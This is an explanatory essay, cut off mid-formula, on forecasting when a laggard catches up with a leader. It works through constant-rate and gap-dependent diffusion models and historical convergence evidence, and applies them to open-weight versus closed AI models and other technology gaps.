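# Forecasting catch-up when the laggard's growth rate depends on its level

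## What a catch-up forecast claims and what it assumes

A catch-up forecast gives the date when a party that is behind on some measure will catch up with the leader. In June 2026 Dborin (2026), in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, fitted a straight line to how long freely downloadable AI models had been taking to match proprietary ones, and the line reached zero on about 3 December 2026. Dborin already doubted the line because an average over 18 separate benchmarks showed no such trend. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted a delay of 93 days on 3 December.

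Economists make catch-up forecasts about national incomes, and manufacturers make them about the cost of a new technology relative to an old one. The usual method measures how fast the gap has been closing and assumes it will keep closing at that speed. This is reasonable when the follower's speed doesn't depend on its position, but it often does. A follower may move fast while it is far behind because it has a lot to copy, then slow down as it gets closer.

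Dborin's forecast concerns two kinds of AI model. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model's trained parameters, or weights. Outsiders can use a closed model only through its developer's service, which hides the steps between input and output. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) defines "open-weight" more strictly, also requiring the tokenizer (the component that cuts text into units), a full account of the architecture and enough code to run the model on any input. "Open source", the phrase in Dborin's title, strictly requires more still. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared sixteen notable open releases with the formal definition of open source and found that none included the recipe for the training data.

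### Level gap and time lag

The leader is the party ahead on a stated measure, and the laggard, or follower, is the party behind. The level gap is the difference or ratio between their scores on the same day. The time lag is how long ago the leader had the laggard's current score. Sicherl (1987), in *A New Measure of Disparities in Development*, proposed the time lag as a statistic in its own right, arguing that economists had looked almost entirely at level gaps.

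In Raschka's figures for 3 December 2026, the best closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368 on an index that combines many tests, and the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337. The level gap was 31 points, or 9%. The time lag was 93 days, counted from when an earlier Claude model reached 337. The lag had been 64 days when Moonshot released Kimi's weights on 4 November, and it grew by a day each day after that because no better open-weight model appeared.

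The two measures can give different answers about whether a laggard is catching up. Suppose that, on an invented test scored out of 100, the leader halves its wrong answers every year and the laggard does the same exactly one year later.

| | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader's score | 60 | 80 | 90 | 95 |
| Laggard's score | 20 | 60 | 80 | 90 |
| Level gap (points) | 40 | 20 | 10 | 5 |
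| Time lag (years) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If the level gap falls from 40 points in year 0 to 20 in year 1, a forecaster who extends the line will predict that the laggard draws level in year 2. In year 2 the gap is 10 points, and the same method gives year 3. If the gap keeps halving, the predicted date will always be one year away, while the laggard's time lag behind the leader does not change.

The ceiling at 100 produces this result, which holds more generally. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues proved it for compute, the processing power of AI chips, in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026). If performance never falls as training compute rises, and the measure of performance has an upper bound, then the difference in score between two developers tends to zero, even if one increases its compute by a larger factor than the other every year forever. A shrinking gap on a bounded test is therefore weak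 evidence of catch-up, because the gap would shrink whether or not the laggard was catching up.

The laggard in the table makes twice as many mistakes as the leader in every column. Whether it has caught up depends on what the score is for. Fogelson and colleagues describe two software engineers who use AI to write code. One checks the work at fixed intervals and wants it to be right within each interval. The best possible result for that engineer is 100%, so the difference between a strong and a weaker model eventually stops mattering. The other wants the model to finish the longest possible task unaided. Task length has no maximum, so the stronger model can stay ahead indefinitely.

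Real data can be just as awkward. Sicherl (1999), in *A New Perspective in Comparative Analysis of Information Society Indicators*, compared the number of internet host computers per 10,000 inhabitants in Finland, then the leader in Europe, and in Slovenia. At the end of 1996 Finland had 612 and Slovenia 70, a ratio of 8.8. By August 1999 the figures were 931 and 116, a ratio of 8.0, so on that measure Slovenia was gaining slightly. Over the same period the time lag went from just under three years to nearly five. The ratio narrowed because Finland's count had almost stopped growing after 1997. The lag widened because Slovenia's growth had slowed as well, and it was now creeping through levels that Finland had passed at great speed in 1994. (Sicherl warned that the source data may have exaggerated the Slovenian slowdown.)

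### The constant-rate formula

The simplest catch-up forecast assumes that both parties grow at steady rates. Let the leader start at level L0 and grow at rate g, and let the laggard start at x0 and grow at rate h, both compounded continuously. After t years the leader stands at L0·e^(gt) and the laggard at x0·e^(ht). They are level at the time T when

L0·e^(gT) = x0·e^(hT).

Dividing both sides by x0·e^(gT) and taking logarithms gives

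T = ln(L0/x0) / (h − g).

The numerator is the size of the gap and the denominator is the speed at which it closes. Sicherl's 1987 paper gives the same expression for the time to full equality between two groups, on the condition that the laggard grows faster. If h equals g, the ratio between them stays constant, and if h is smaller, it widens.

Suppose the laggard stands at a quarter of the leader's level and doubles every year, while the leader grows 50% a year. Then h = ln 2 = 0.693, g = ln 1.5 = 0.405, and

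T = ln 4 / (0.693 − 0.405) = 1.386 / 0.288 ≈ 4.8 years.

The result is easy to check by hand. Each year the ratio of leader to laggard shrinks by a factor of 1.5/2, or 0.75, so it runs 4, 3, 2.25, 1.69, 1.27, 0.95, and falls below 1 shortly before the end of the fifth year. The formula needs continuous growth rates. Using the annual rates instead, 1.0 for the laggard and 0.5 for the leader, gives 2.8 years, which is about two years too short.

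The 4.8 years are easy to confuse with two other durations. The laggard will reach the leader's *present* level in two years, after two doublings, but by then the leader will be at 2.25 times that level. The time lag today is ln 4 / ln 1.5, or about 3.4 years, because the leader took that long to quadruple. All three are reasonable answers to how far behind the laggard is, so a forecast is hard to check unless the forecaster specifies which one it gives.

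The date is much more sensitive to the growth rates than to the starting gap. If the laggard is at a fifth of the leader's level instead of a quarter, T rises from 4.8 years to 5.6. If its growth is 75% a year instead of 100%, T rises to nine years, and at 60% to more than 21. The denominator is a small difference between two larger numbers, so a modest error in either one changes the date substantially.

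Dborin's line applies a similar formula directly to the time lag, dividing the present lag by the rate at which it has been shrinking. The lag shrinks only if the laggard repeats the leader's progress faster than the leader made it. Using the same index as Dborin, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) put the open-weight lag at 9.8 months in December 2024 and 3.4 months in June 2026, so open-weight developers covered about 24 months of closed-model progress in 18 months. Extending the line assumes that they keep up this pace until the lag is gone. Strictly, it also assumes that they keep it up afterwards and pull ahead, when they no longer have anyone to follow.

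### The hidden assumption

The formula holds only if h stays constant while x rises. This is a strong assumption in the worked example. The leader stands at seven times its present level at the crossing, so the laggard has to grow 28-fold and double as quickly at the end of that climb as at the beginning. It may fail to do so for three common reasons.

Part of a follower's growth comes from imitating, buying or learning from the leader's work, and this part shrinks as the follower catches up. In AI, one route is distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the outputs of another. A stronger model's outputs can raise a weaker model towards its level, but they help less as the two converge, leaving the follower to rely on its own research. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) includes this effect in a model of two rival AI powers. In its main scenario, the follower is six months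 behind but needs twelve months to catch a leader that has stopped completely, because it gains less from the leader's work as the gap closes.

In many industries, unit cost falls by a roughly fixed percentage each time cumulative output doubles, a regularity known as the experience curve. If annual output is constant, each doubling takes longer than the last. A new factory that makes 100 units a year goes from 100 to 200 cumulative units in one year, from 200 to 400 in two, and from 400 to 800 in four. If each doubling cuts unit cost by 20%, the first of these cuts takes one year and the third takes four, even though the factory learns just as well. Unit cost can keep falling at the same annual rate only if annual output grows.

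Some laggards cannot absorb what the leader knows. A country without engineers gains little from a published blueprint, and a laboratory without enough chips gains little from a published training method. Below some threshold, a laggard may fall further behind even though there is plenty to copy. The constant-rate forecast can then err in either direction. It gives no crossing date for a laggard that is growing more slowly than the leader, and it will be wrong if that laggard later passes the threshold and speeds up. The other two failures mostly make the predicted date too early, because the forecaster measured the laggard's growth when catching up was easier.

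There is some direct evidence from AI that speed depends on position. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) statistically compares developers' successive models and finds that developers improved most in the capabilities where they had lagged. After controlling for the level of a developer's own previous model, it finds no detectable effect from the strength of the rival's best model. That fits diminishing returns, where low scores are easier to raise, somewhat better than it fits copying, though the data are observational and cannot settle the mechanism. The mechanism matters to a forecaster because growth that slows because the laggard's own level is high will slow wherever the leader is, whereas growth that depends on copying can pick up again when the leader moves ahead.

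### Three gaps in AI, and who needs the dates

In Mozilla's September 2026 comparison, the best open-weight model was three index points behind the closed leader at 60% of the price, so a buyer choosing a supplier for several years wants to know whether that gap will last. Regulators are concerned about misuse. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that open-weight models are more exposed to attack and have fewer well-studied defences than closed models, whose developers limit misuse partly by filtering what passes through their service and enforcing rules on users. If downloadable models reach the capabilities that worry regulators only months after closed ones, rules aimed at a handful of companies will not be enough. On Epoch AI's index (2026), the average lag in the first five months of 2026 was four months, and the level gap was 8 points.

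The United States and China compete over compute, measured either as the stock of installed chips or as the amount used. The United States restricts the sale of advanced AI chips to China. Officials who set those limits have to judge how soon Chinese factories could make up the difference, and whether the limits change how fast they do so.

In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry found in October 2026 that the best open-weight model had the hacking skills of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. A security team can treat this lag as a rough estimate of how long it has to fix the weaknesses a new closed model can find before anyone can download a model that finds them too.

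## How the forecast changes when the laggard's speed depends on the gap

The constant-rate formula assumes the laggard grows at a fixed rate h until it catches up with the leader. In the 1960s, economists studying how technology spreads began to drop that assumption. They split the laggard's growth rate into its own progress, which would continue with nothing left to copy, and a part that depends on how far behind it is. The resulting equation has an exact solution, and the forecast depends mainly on whether the laggard's own progress is slower than, equal to or faster than the leader's.

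### The gap equation

The algebra is simplest in logarithms. On a logarithmic scale, a party that grows by a steady percentage gains the same amount every month, so a growth rate becomes a speed and a ratio between two levels becomes a distance. The gap, G, is the natural logarithm of the leader's level minus the natural logarithm of the laggard's. G is ln 4 = 1.386 when the leader's level is four times the laggard's, 0.693 when it is twice the laggard's, and zero when the two are equal.

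For convenience, the monthly examples that follow use the distance the leader normally covers in a month as the unit of distance, so the leader's speed is 1. As long as the leader keeps that speed, the level gap equals the time lag in months, and a gap of 6 means that the leader was at the laggard's present level six months ago.

Suppose the leader advances at speed g and the laggard at speed a + cG, where G is the gap between them. The laggard's own progress, a, is the speed it would reach if there were nothing to copy. The term cG is diffusion, the speed it gains from the leader's work. The closing rate, c, is the share of the gap that diffusion removes per month. With c = 0.1, diffusion adds 1.2 units a month to the laggard's speed when it is 12 units behind, but only 0.3 units a month when it is 3 units behind.

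The gap grows by whatever the leader adds and shrinks by whatever the laggard adds, so its rate of change, G′, is

G′ = g − (a + cG) = g − a − cG.

The gap stops changing when G′ is zero, which happens at

S = (g − a)/c.

This is the steady lag, the gap at which own progress and diffusion together just match the leader's speed. Because g − a equals cS, the equation also reads G′ = −c(G − S). The distance between the gap and the steady lag therefore shrinks by the same percentage every month, as a decaying quantity does, and from a starting gap G0 the solution is

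G(t) = S + (G0 − S)·e^(−ct).

That distance halves every 0.693/c months, or about every seven months when c = 0.1.

The equation goes back to Nelson and Phelps's *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth* (1966). Their leader is the best technology anyone knows how to use, and their laggard is the technology firms actually use. The laggard improves in proportion to the gap, by a factor that rises with education, and makes no progress of its own (a = 0). Benhabib and Spiegel's *Human Capital and Technology Diffusion* (2002) added own progress and compared countries by total factor productivity, the output a country gets from a given amount of labour and capital. Gan uses the equation in the form above for two rival AI powers.

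The economists measure the gap as a ratio minus one, while the version above uses the logarithm of the ratio. The choice hardly matters when the gap is small but matters substantially when it is wide. In Benhabib and Spiegel's version, the laggard settles at a fraction c/(c + g − a) of the leader's level. If the leader grows 2% a year (g), the laggard's own progress is 1% (a) and c is 5%, that fraction is 83%, compared with 82% in the logarithmic version. If c is only 1%, the fractions are 50% and 37%.

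Proportional diffusion is also an assumption, and for AI there is only a rough check on it. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* uses ratings from March 2024 to September 2026 on LM Arena, where people vote between two models' answers. Among the 12 developers with enough releases, a 10-point larger gap to the best rival in a category went with 4.8 points more improvement at the next release. The slope was positive for 10 of the 12 and steepest among weaker models, so a single c is at best an average. The estimate is also per release, not per month. The pattern appears mainly in categories where the developer is weak, not in those where rivals are unusually strong, so diminishing returns may explain more of it than diffusion does.

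### Case 1: own progress is slower than the leader's

If a is below g, the steady lag is positive. The gap shrinks towards it and never closes.

Suppose the gap is 12, the steady lag is 3 and c is 0.1 a month. With the leader moving at 1 a month, this means own progress of 0.7, because (1 − 0.7)/0.1 = 3. At the start the laggard moves at 0.7 + 1.2 = 1.9 a month, so the gap is closing by 0.9 a month. A forecaster who extends that speed expects parity in 12/0.9 = 13.3 months. The true gap at that date is

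3 + 9·e^(−1.33) ≈ 5.4.

The forecaster can draw a new line and try again, with the following results.

| Month | Gap | Closing speed per month | Further wait on a straight line | Predicted parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.90 | 13.3 months | month 13 |
| 10 | 6.3 | 0.33 | 19.1 months | month 29 |
| 20 | 4.2 | 0.12 | 34.6 months | month 55 |
| 30 | 3.4 | 0.04 | 77 months | month 107 |

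With each month that passes, the predicted date moves more than a month later. In practice the error is usually larger, because forecasters rarely know the current closing speed and instead fit a line to past observations. At month 10, the average speed over the previous ten months was 0.57 a month, well above the current 0.33. A line with that slope predicts parity in 11 months, compared with 19 in the table, but the laggard never reaches parity.

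More copying shrinks the steady lag but doesn't eliminate it. Doubling c to 0.2 halves the lag to 1.5, and doubling c again halves the lag again, but the lag reaches zero only if a rises to equal g. Nelson and Phelps found the same pattern. In their model, education reduces the equilibrium gap by raising the closing rate, and a faster frontier increases it. If firms remove a tenth of the gap each year, the frontier settles 20% above practice when it advances 2% a year and 30% above when it advances 3%.

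In the long run the laggard grows as fast as the leader, however weak its own progress. Benhabib and Spiegel compare the leader to a locomotive that pulls the other countries along at its own growth rate. In the example the laggard ends up at speed 1, of which 0.7 comes from its own progress and 0.3 from diffusion. A forecaster cannot infer this split from the growth rate alone, and so cannot tell whether the laggard could sustain that speed by itself.

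A laggard can also start closer than its steady lag, for instance after a one-off jump. The gap then widens, and a constant-rate forecast now overstates it. Suppose the gap is 1 and the steady lag is still 3. The gap is growing by 0.2 a month, so a constant-rate forecast puts it at 5 after 20 months. It will actually be 2.7, and it will never exceed 3.

### Case 2: own progress equals the leader's

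If a equals g, the steady lag is zero and the solution reduces to G(t) = G0·e^(−ct). The gap loses the same percentage every month. Its size is G and it is closing at cG, so a straight line drawn at any date predicts parity after a further

G/(cG) = 1/c.

With c = 0.1, the forecast time to catch up is ten months, whether the gap is 12 or 0.12. A forecaster who repeats the calculation every day will therefore predict a catch-up date one day later each time.

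A forecaster who measures the speed over the past s months instead gets a time to parity of s/(e^(cs) − 1) months, which is also constant. With c = 0.1 and a one-year window, parity always appears to be about 5.2 months away. In the invented test with a ceiling of 100, the gap halved every year and the window was one year, so the same formula gives the constant forecast of one year. The gap follows the same kind of curve in both cases, although it shrinks because of the ceiling in the test and because of diffusion here.

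The gap never reaches exactly zero, but it eventually becomes too small to measure or to matter. A forecast of parity in this case needs to state how small a gap counts as level, because the date depends on that threshold. With c = 0.1, a gap of 12 takes 25 months to fall to 1 and 48 months to fall to 0.1.

Lucas (2007), in *Trade and the Diffusion of the Industrial Revolution*, modelled a leading economy whose income per head grows 2% a year. A follower's growth rate is 2% multiplied by the ratio of the leader's income per head to its own, raised to a power of about two-thirds. At parity the follower would grow at the leader's rate, so this is a curved version of Case 2. Lucas fitted the model to growth between 1960 and 2000 in economies that met a test of openness to trade, and the poorest of them grew more slowly than it implies.

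A country at 0.3 of American income, which Lucas gives as the rough position of Poland, Uruguay or Mexico, has a potential growth rate of 4.5% in this model. Its logarithmic gap is 1.20 and is closing by 0.0246 a year, so a straight-line forecast predicts parity in 49 years. Lucas's exact solution puts the country at only 60% of the leader's income by then, and a new straight-line forecast from that point gives another 63 years. As the gap narrows, the forecast wait levels off at 1/(0.02 × 2/3) = 75 years. Lucas found that exponents from 0.5 to 0.83 fit about equally well, which would put that limit between 100 years (for 0.5) and 60 years (for 0.83).

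Few observations are enough to fit a line, and many more are needed to tell these cases apart. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* reports that the rating gap between the first and the tenth model on LM Arena fell by 53% between July 2024 and September 2026. If it keeps falling by the same number of points, it reaches zero in about August 2028. If it keeps falling by the same percentage, about a quarter of the original gap will be left at that date. With a positive steady lag, more than that will be left. The start and end points alone are consistent with all three. (The tenth place also changes hands, so this is the gap to a position, not to one developer.)

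### Case 3: own progress is faster, or the leader stops

If a is above g, the gap does close. The difference a − g is the laggard's net own progress, n. When the leader has stopped altogether, g is zero and n is simply a. The gap equation becomes

G′ = −n − cG,

and both terms now shrink the gap. To find when it reaches zero, note that the quantity G + n/c decays by a constant percentage. It starts at G0 + n/c and has fallen to n/c when the gap is zero. The time T that this takes satisfies

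e^(cT) = (G0 + n/c)/(n/c) = 1 + cG0/n.

Write u for cG0/n. This is the ratio of diffusion to net own progress at the start. If u is 4, diffusion accounts for four-fifths of the speed at which the gap begins to close. Then

T = (1/c)·ln(1 + u).

Gan derives this formula for a leader that stops, and also gives the crossing time for a leader that slows to below the follower's speed.

The constant-rate forecast uses the closing speed at the start, which is n + cG0, or n(1 + u). It gives G0/(n(1 + u)). Dividing the true time by this one, and using the fact that n/(cG0) is 1/u, gives

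true time / constant-rate time = (1 + u)·ln(1 + u)/u.

The factor depends on u alone.

| u | Share of the initial closing speed from diffusion | True time divided by constant-rate time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9% | 1.05 |
| 1 | 50% | 1.39 |
| 4 | 80% | 2.01 |
| 10 | 91% | 2.64 |
| 100 | 99% | 4.66 |

When diffusion is small, the factor is close to 1 + u/2 and tends to 1, because nearly all of the speed comes from the laggard's own progress, which doesn't slow as the gap closes. When diffusion is large, the laggard covers most of the distance quickly, then finishes at its own slow pace. The factor then grows without limit, but only about as fast as the logarithm of u. A laggard that gets 99% of its initial closing speed from diffusion takes less than five times as long as the straight line suggests.

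In another example, g = 1, a = 0.2, the gap is 6 and c = 2/15 (about 0.133). While the leader moves, the steady lag is 0.8/c = 6, so the laggard stays six months behind, moving at speed 1, with 0.2 from its own work and 0.8 from diffusion. When the leader stops, the constant-rate forecast is six months, because the laggard has been covering one month of progress per month. But u is 0.8/0.2 = 4, so T is 7.5 × ln 5 ≈ 12 months.

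| Months after the leader stops | Gap | Laggard's speed per month |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 0.67 |
| 6 | 1.9 | 0.45 |
| 9 | 0.8 | 0.30 |
| 12 | 0.0 | 0.20 |

The laggard covers more than two-thirds of the distance in the first six months and needs another six for the rest. By the end it is moving at a fifth of its original speed.

Six months would be the right answer under the simpler of the two models Nelson and Phelps considered, in which practice follows the frontier with a fixed delay. The laggard then repeats the leader's path and arrives exactly six months after the leader stops. Nelson and Phelps found this model unsatisfactory because the delay should depend on how profitable the unused techniques are. While the leader moves at a steady speed, nobody can tell the two models apart by watching the gap. They differ only once the leader changes speed, and by then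 a forecast based on the wrong model is already off by a factor of two.

The same difficulty applies to the split between own progress and diffusion. Many combinations of a and c produce a steady lag of six months behind a leader moving at speed 1, but three of them give very different results once the leader stops.

| Own progress, a | Closing rate, c | u | Time to catch a stopped leader |
|---|---|---|---|
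| 0.5 | 0.083 | 1 | 8.3 months |
| 0.2 | 0.133 | 4 | 12.1 months |
| 0.05 | 0.158 | 19 | 18.9 months |

A long record of a stable gap does not narrow this range, so the forecaster needs separate evidence about what the laggard can do alone. Gan, for instance, derived the value of u for AI from an assumed lag and an assumed catch-up time rather than measuring it. Once the forecaster has settled on a and c, small errors in them matter much less. In the example, cutting either by 10% while holding the other fixed lengthens the twelve months by about 0.6 of a month.

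While the leader is stopped, the time lag is a poor guide to how much of the level gap has closed. Six months after the stop, the laggard is at a level that the leader passed 7.9 months earlier, 1.9 months before it stopped. The time lag has therefore grown from 6 months to 7.9, even though more than two-thirds of the level gap has closed. When the laggard draws level, 12 months have passed since the leader first reached that level.

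A leader that slows down without stopping may never be overtaken. If its speed drops from 1 to 0.5 in the same example, the steady lag falls to (0.5 − 0.2)/0.133 = 2.25, and the gap shrinks to that level and stays there. The laggard overtakes only if the leader's speed falls below 0.2, the laggard's own progress. At a leader speed of 0.1, net own progress is 0.1 and u is 8, so the laggard catches up in 16.5 months, compared with 6.7 months in the constant-rate forecast.

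### Case 4: the leader's speed keeps rising

In all the cases so far, the leader moves at a steady speed or stops. If the leader keeps speeding up, the level gap and the time lag no longer move together.

The level gap is the distance the leader has covered since it was where the laggard is now, so it equals the time lag multiplied by the leader's average speed over that period. If the lag is fixed and the leader speeds up, the gap grows. Suppose the lag stays at six months and the leader's speed doubles every year, starting from 1 unit a month. The gap is 5.1 units at the start, 10.1 after a year and 20.3 after two. A forecaster who tracks the time lag would see a stable race even though the level gap quadrupled in two years.

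Gap-dependent growth produces roughly this pattern by itself. Suppose the laggard with own progress of 0.2 and a closing rate of 0.133 is holding steady six months behind when the leader's speed begins to double every year. As the gap widens, the laggard receives more diffusion and speeds up too, but always after the leader. After two years the gap is 19.5, but the time lag has fallen slightly to 5.7 months, which looks like progress for the laggard. If the acceleration continues, the lag settles at about 6.2 months while the gap goes on doubling every year. A constant-rate forecast made at the start, when both were moving at 1, has the gap staying at 6.

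Dividing the gap by the lag gives the leader's speed. In October 2025 Epoch AI put open-weight models an average of 3 months and about 7 points behind the best closed models on its capability index, which implies that closed models were gaining about 2.3 points a month. Its figures for the first five months of 2026, 4 months and 8 points, imply about 2 points a month. These rounded figures show no sign that the leader was speeding up on that index. On the index that yaroslavvb used, the best open-weight model scored 51 in June 2026 and the best closed model scored 60. With a lag of 3.4 months, closed models were gaining roughly 2.6 points a month, though on a different scale.

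Whether a leader is speeding up can depend on the scale, but the time lag doesn't, because changing the scale doesn't change the dates when each party reaches a given level. In the invented test with a ceiling of 100, the level gap in points halved every year. Fogelson and colleagues point out that a bounded score often has an unbounded counterpart, such as the number of nines of reliability, which counts how many times the error rate has fallen by a factor of ten. Measured in nines, both parties in the invented test advance at a constant speed and the gap between them never changes. The time lag is one year on either scale.

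Their theorem also covers a laggard that falls further behind in time while the gap in level shrinks. Suppose two developers start with equal computing power, and the leader's grows fourfold a year while the laggard's doubles. After t years the laggard has the computing power that the leader had after t/2 years, so the time lag is t/2 years and keeps growing. But the level gap on any bounded score tends to zero. On an unbounded score, given reasonably smooth growth, the gap closes only if the score rises more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of computing power. If the score rises in proportion to the logarithm of computing power, the gap widens without limit.

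### The sign of the error

Constant-rate forecasts err in the laggard's favour in all four cases. The exception is a laggard that starts closer than its steady lag.

| Case | What the gap does | Constant-rate forecast | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Own progress slower than the leader (a < g) | Moves to the steady lag (g − a)/c and never closes | Parity on a definite date, or endless widening if the gap starts below the steady lag | Predicts a parity that never comes; if the gap starts below the steady lag, overstates the widening |
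| 2. Own progress equal to the leader (a = g) | Shrinks by a constant percentage and never quite reaches zero | Parity 1/c from today, whatever today's date | Too early on every date |
| 3. Own progress faster, or leader stopped (a > g) | Closes after (1/c)·ln(1 + u) | Parity after G0/(n(1 + u)) | Too early, by the factor (1 + u)·ln(1 + u)/u |
| 4. Leader's speed keeps rising | Level gap grows while the time lag stays roughly fixed | Gap stays the same or widens only at today's speed | Future gap too small |

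## Why followers grow fast at first and may then stall

The gap equation assumes that the further behind a follower is, the more it gains from the leader's work, without limit. Economic historians proposed this idea before the equation existed, but with conditions that the equation leaves out.

### Why being behind can help

Marx thought that backward countries would industrialise in the same way as the advanced ones had. Gerschenkron (1962), in *Economic Backwardness in Historical Perspective*, considered this only half true. He argued that in several important cases a backward country industrialised differently because it was backward, and that one of the differences was speed. Barsby (1969), in *Economic Backwardness and the Characteristics of Development*, restates this claim about nineteenth-century Europe as a testable hypothesis that the more backward a country was just before its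 first spurt of industrialisation, the faster its manufacturing then grew.

Abramovitz (1986), in *Catching Up, Forging Ahead, and Falling Behind*, attributed followers' fast early growth to replacing machines that use outdated technology. Suppose output per worker on the newest machines rises by 2% a year and machines last 20 years. The leader always buys the newest model, so each replacement raises its output per worker by about 49%. The follower's 20-year-old machine may already have been 30 years out of date when the follower bought it. Replacing it with the newest model makes up 50 years of progress at once and raises output per worker by 169%. The next replacement, 20 years later, raises it by only 49%, the same as for the leader.

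As new machines arrive, investment also rises because modernising is profitable, and people leave farming and petty trade for more productive work. These gains run out too. For example, a country can gain only once from allocating resources better between firms. *Catching up and falling behind* (Stokey, 2014) cites an estimate that this accounted for about a third of the 6.2% annual productivity growth in Chinese manufacturing between 1993 and 2004.

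Nelson and Phelps used education to explain why some followers copy faster than others. Their evidence came from American farming, where better-educated farmers adopted profitable innovations earlier. Those farmers could read technical journals and tell promising ideas from bad ones, while farmers who couldn't were prudent to wait until a neighbour had succeeded. In Nelson and Phelps's models, extra education raises output only while the frontier is moving, because otherwise there is nothing new to adopt.

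*Technological Diffusion, Convergence, and Growth* (Barro and Sala-i-Martin, 1995) models a country's technology as the number of products it knows how to make. The leader has to invent new products, while the follower can copy them, which is cheaper at first but gets more expensive as fewer uncopied products remain. Suppose the cost of copying one more product is proportional to the share of the leader's products that the follower already makes, and that the follower spends a fixed part of its income on copying. If it grows 8% a year when it makes 20% of the leader's products, it grows 4% at 40% and 2% at 80%. If the leader also grows 2% a year, the follower stops catching up at 80%.

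### Social capability

Whatever kept a country poor, such as weak schools or banks that cannot finance large firms, usually also limits how much technology it can copy. Abramovitz called the missing qualities "social capability", which includes education, experience of running large enterprises, financial markets that can raise capital for them, and openness to competition and new firms. He concluded that the potential for rapid growth is greatest where a country is "technologically backward but socially advanced".

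Abramovitz conceded that nobody knows just what social capability means or how to measure it. This is a serious problem for forecasters, because they can always say afterwards that a country that caught up must have had enough of it. Social capability also changes during catch-up. A country that adopts modern methods may improve its schools and firms as it gains experience. As its consumers grow richer, they also buy more of what the leader's consumers buy, which makes the leader's methods easier to borrow. Abramovitz therefore regarded the slowdown near the leader as a tendency that a follower can overcome for a time.

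Abramovitz's historical test used the economist Angus Maddison's estimates of output per hour in 16 industrial countries. For each period, he ranked the countries by productivity at the start and by growth over the period, and correlated the two rankings. A correlation of −1 means the least productive country grew fastest, the next least productive grew second fastest, and so on.

| Period | Rank correlation between starting productivity and growth |
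|---|---|
| 1870–1913 | −0.59 |
| 1913–1938 | −0.70 |
| 1938–1950 | +0.48 |
| 1950–1960 | −0.81 |
| 1960–1973 | −0.90 |
| 1973–1979 | −0.13 |

Over the whole 109 years the correlation was −0.97. The 15 countries other than the United States also converged on one another, with the standard deviation of their productivity falling from half their average to 15% of it. But on average they made no net gain on the United States between 1870 and 1979. Part of Abramovitz's explanation is that the best technology of the period suited a country with a huge home market and abundant land and minerals, so followers could not use it equally well.

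The strength of catch-up has varied as much between periods as between countries. The Second World War widened the average gap behind the United States by 39%. The strongest catch-up in the record came after the war, when Europe and Japan had both a large backlog of American methods to adopt and the ability to use them. Catch-up followed a very regular pattern for more than two decades up to 1973. That pattern almost disappeared over the next six years, though this is a short period.

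### The exponential and logistic forms

Benhabib and Spiegel wrote down two versions of diffusion that look alike and have very different consequences for poor countries. Let Ai be the follower's productivity, Am the leader's and c the closing rate. The two versions of the follower's growth from diffusion are

exponential: c(Am/Ai − 1)

logistic: c(1 − Ai/Am).

The logistic version multiplies the exponential one by Ai/Am, which is close to 1 for a follower near the leader and close to zero for one far behind. The table shows the growth each version adds when c is 2% a year, with the logarithmic version from the previous section between them.

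| Follower's level as a share of the leader's | Exponential | Logarithmic | Logistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 2.0% | 1.4% | 1.0% |
| 25% | 6.0% | 2.8% | 1.5% |
| 10% | 18.0% | 4.6% | 1.8% |
| 5% | 38.0% | 6.0% | 1.9% |

Data on countries above half the leader's level can hardly distinguish the three versions. At 5% of the leader's level, the exponential version implies faster growth than any country has sustained, while the logistic version never adds more than c to growth, however much there is to copy.

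The choice between the exponential and logistic forms depends on what one assumes about the cost of copying. In Barro and Sala-i-Martin's model, the cost falls towards zero as the follower drops further behind, so every follower eventually grows at the leader's rate, as in the exponential form. Benhabib and Spiegel showed that a small change to the model, a minimum cost of copying, gives the logistic form. A minimum seems plausible, because the newest methods suit places with a lot of machinery and skilled labour per worker, and may be of little use to a country with neither.

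The threshold follows in a few lines. Let B be the follower's share of the leader's level, Ai/Am. With own progress a and a leader growing at g, B changes at the proportional rate

a + c(1 − B) − g.

When B is close to zero, this is a + c − g. If a + c is larger than g, the share rises until the expression reaches zero, at

B = 1 − (g − a)/c.

If a + c is smaller than g, the expression is negative at every B. The follower then grows more slowly than the leader even when it has everything left to copy, and its share shrinks towards zero. The logistic follower settles at a positive share only if the steady lag S is below 1, and that share is 1 − S of the leader's level. The exponential and logarithmic versions settle at a positive share for any S.

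Two hypothetical countries both start at 10% of the leader's level and make 0.5% progress a year on their own (a), while the leader grows 2%. The first has better schools and a closing rate (c) of 3%, so a + c is 3.5%, above the leader's growth rate. The second has a closing rate of 1%, so a + c is 1.5%, below it.

| Year | First country (share of leader's level) | Second country (share of leader's level) |
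|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 50 | 17% | 7.5% |
| 100 | 26% | 5.6% |
| 200 | 42% | 3.3% |
| Long run | 50% | 0% |

The first country starts out growing 3.2% a year. At that rate it would catch up with the leader after 192 years, but by then it will have reached only 41% of the leader's level and be close to stalling. There is little warning of this for decades, because a country so far behind already receives nearly all the diffusion it can get and slows only gradually. After 50 years it is still growing 3.0% a year.

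The second country grows 1.4% a year at first and never more than 1.5%. The constant-rate forecast works well here, predicting that the country will be at 3.0% of the leader's level after 200 years, when the true figure is 3.3%. The forecast fails only if the closing rate rises. If better schooling raised c from 1% to 3%, the second country would start to catch up, and its past growth would have given a forecaster no reason to expect it.

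### The test on 84 countries

Benhabib and Spiegel compared the two forms on 84 countries from 1960 to 1995. Productivity here is again total factor productivity, and they measured education as average years of schooling among people over 25. Own progress and the closing rate were both proportional to the logarithm of schooling. To let the data choose between the forms, they wrote diffusion as

(c/s)(1 − B^s),

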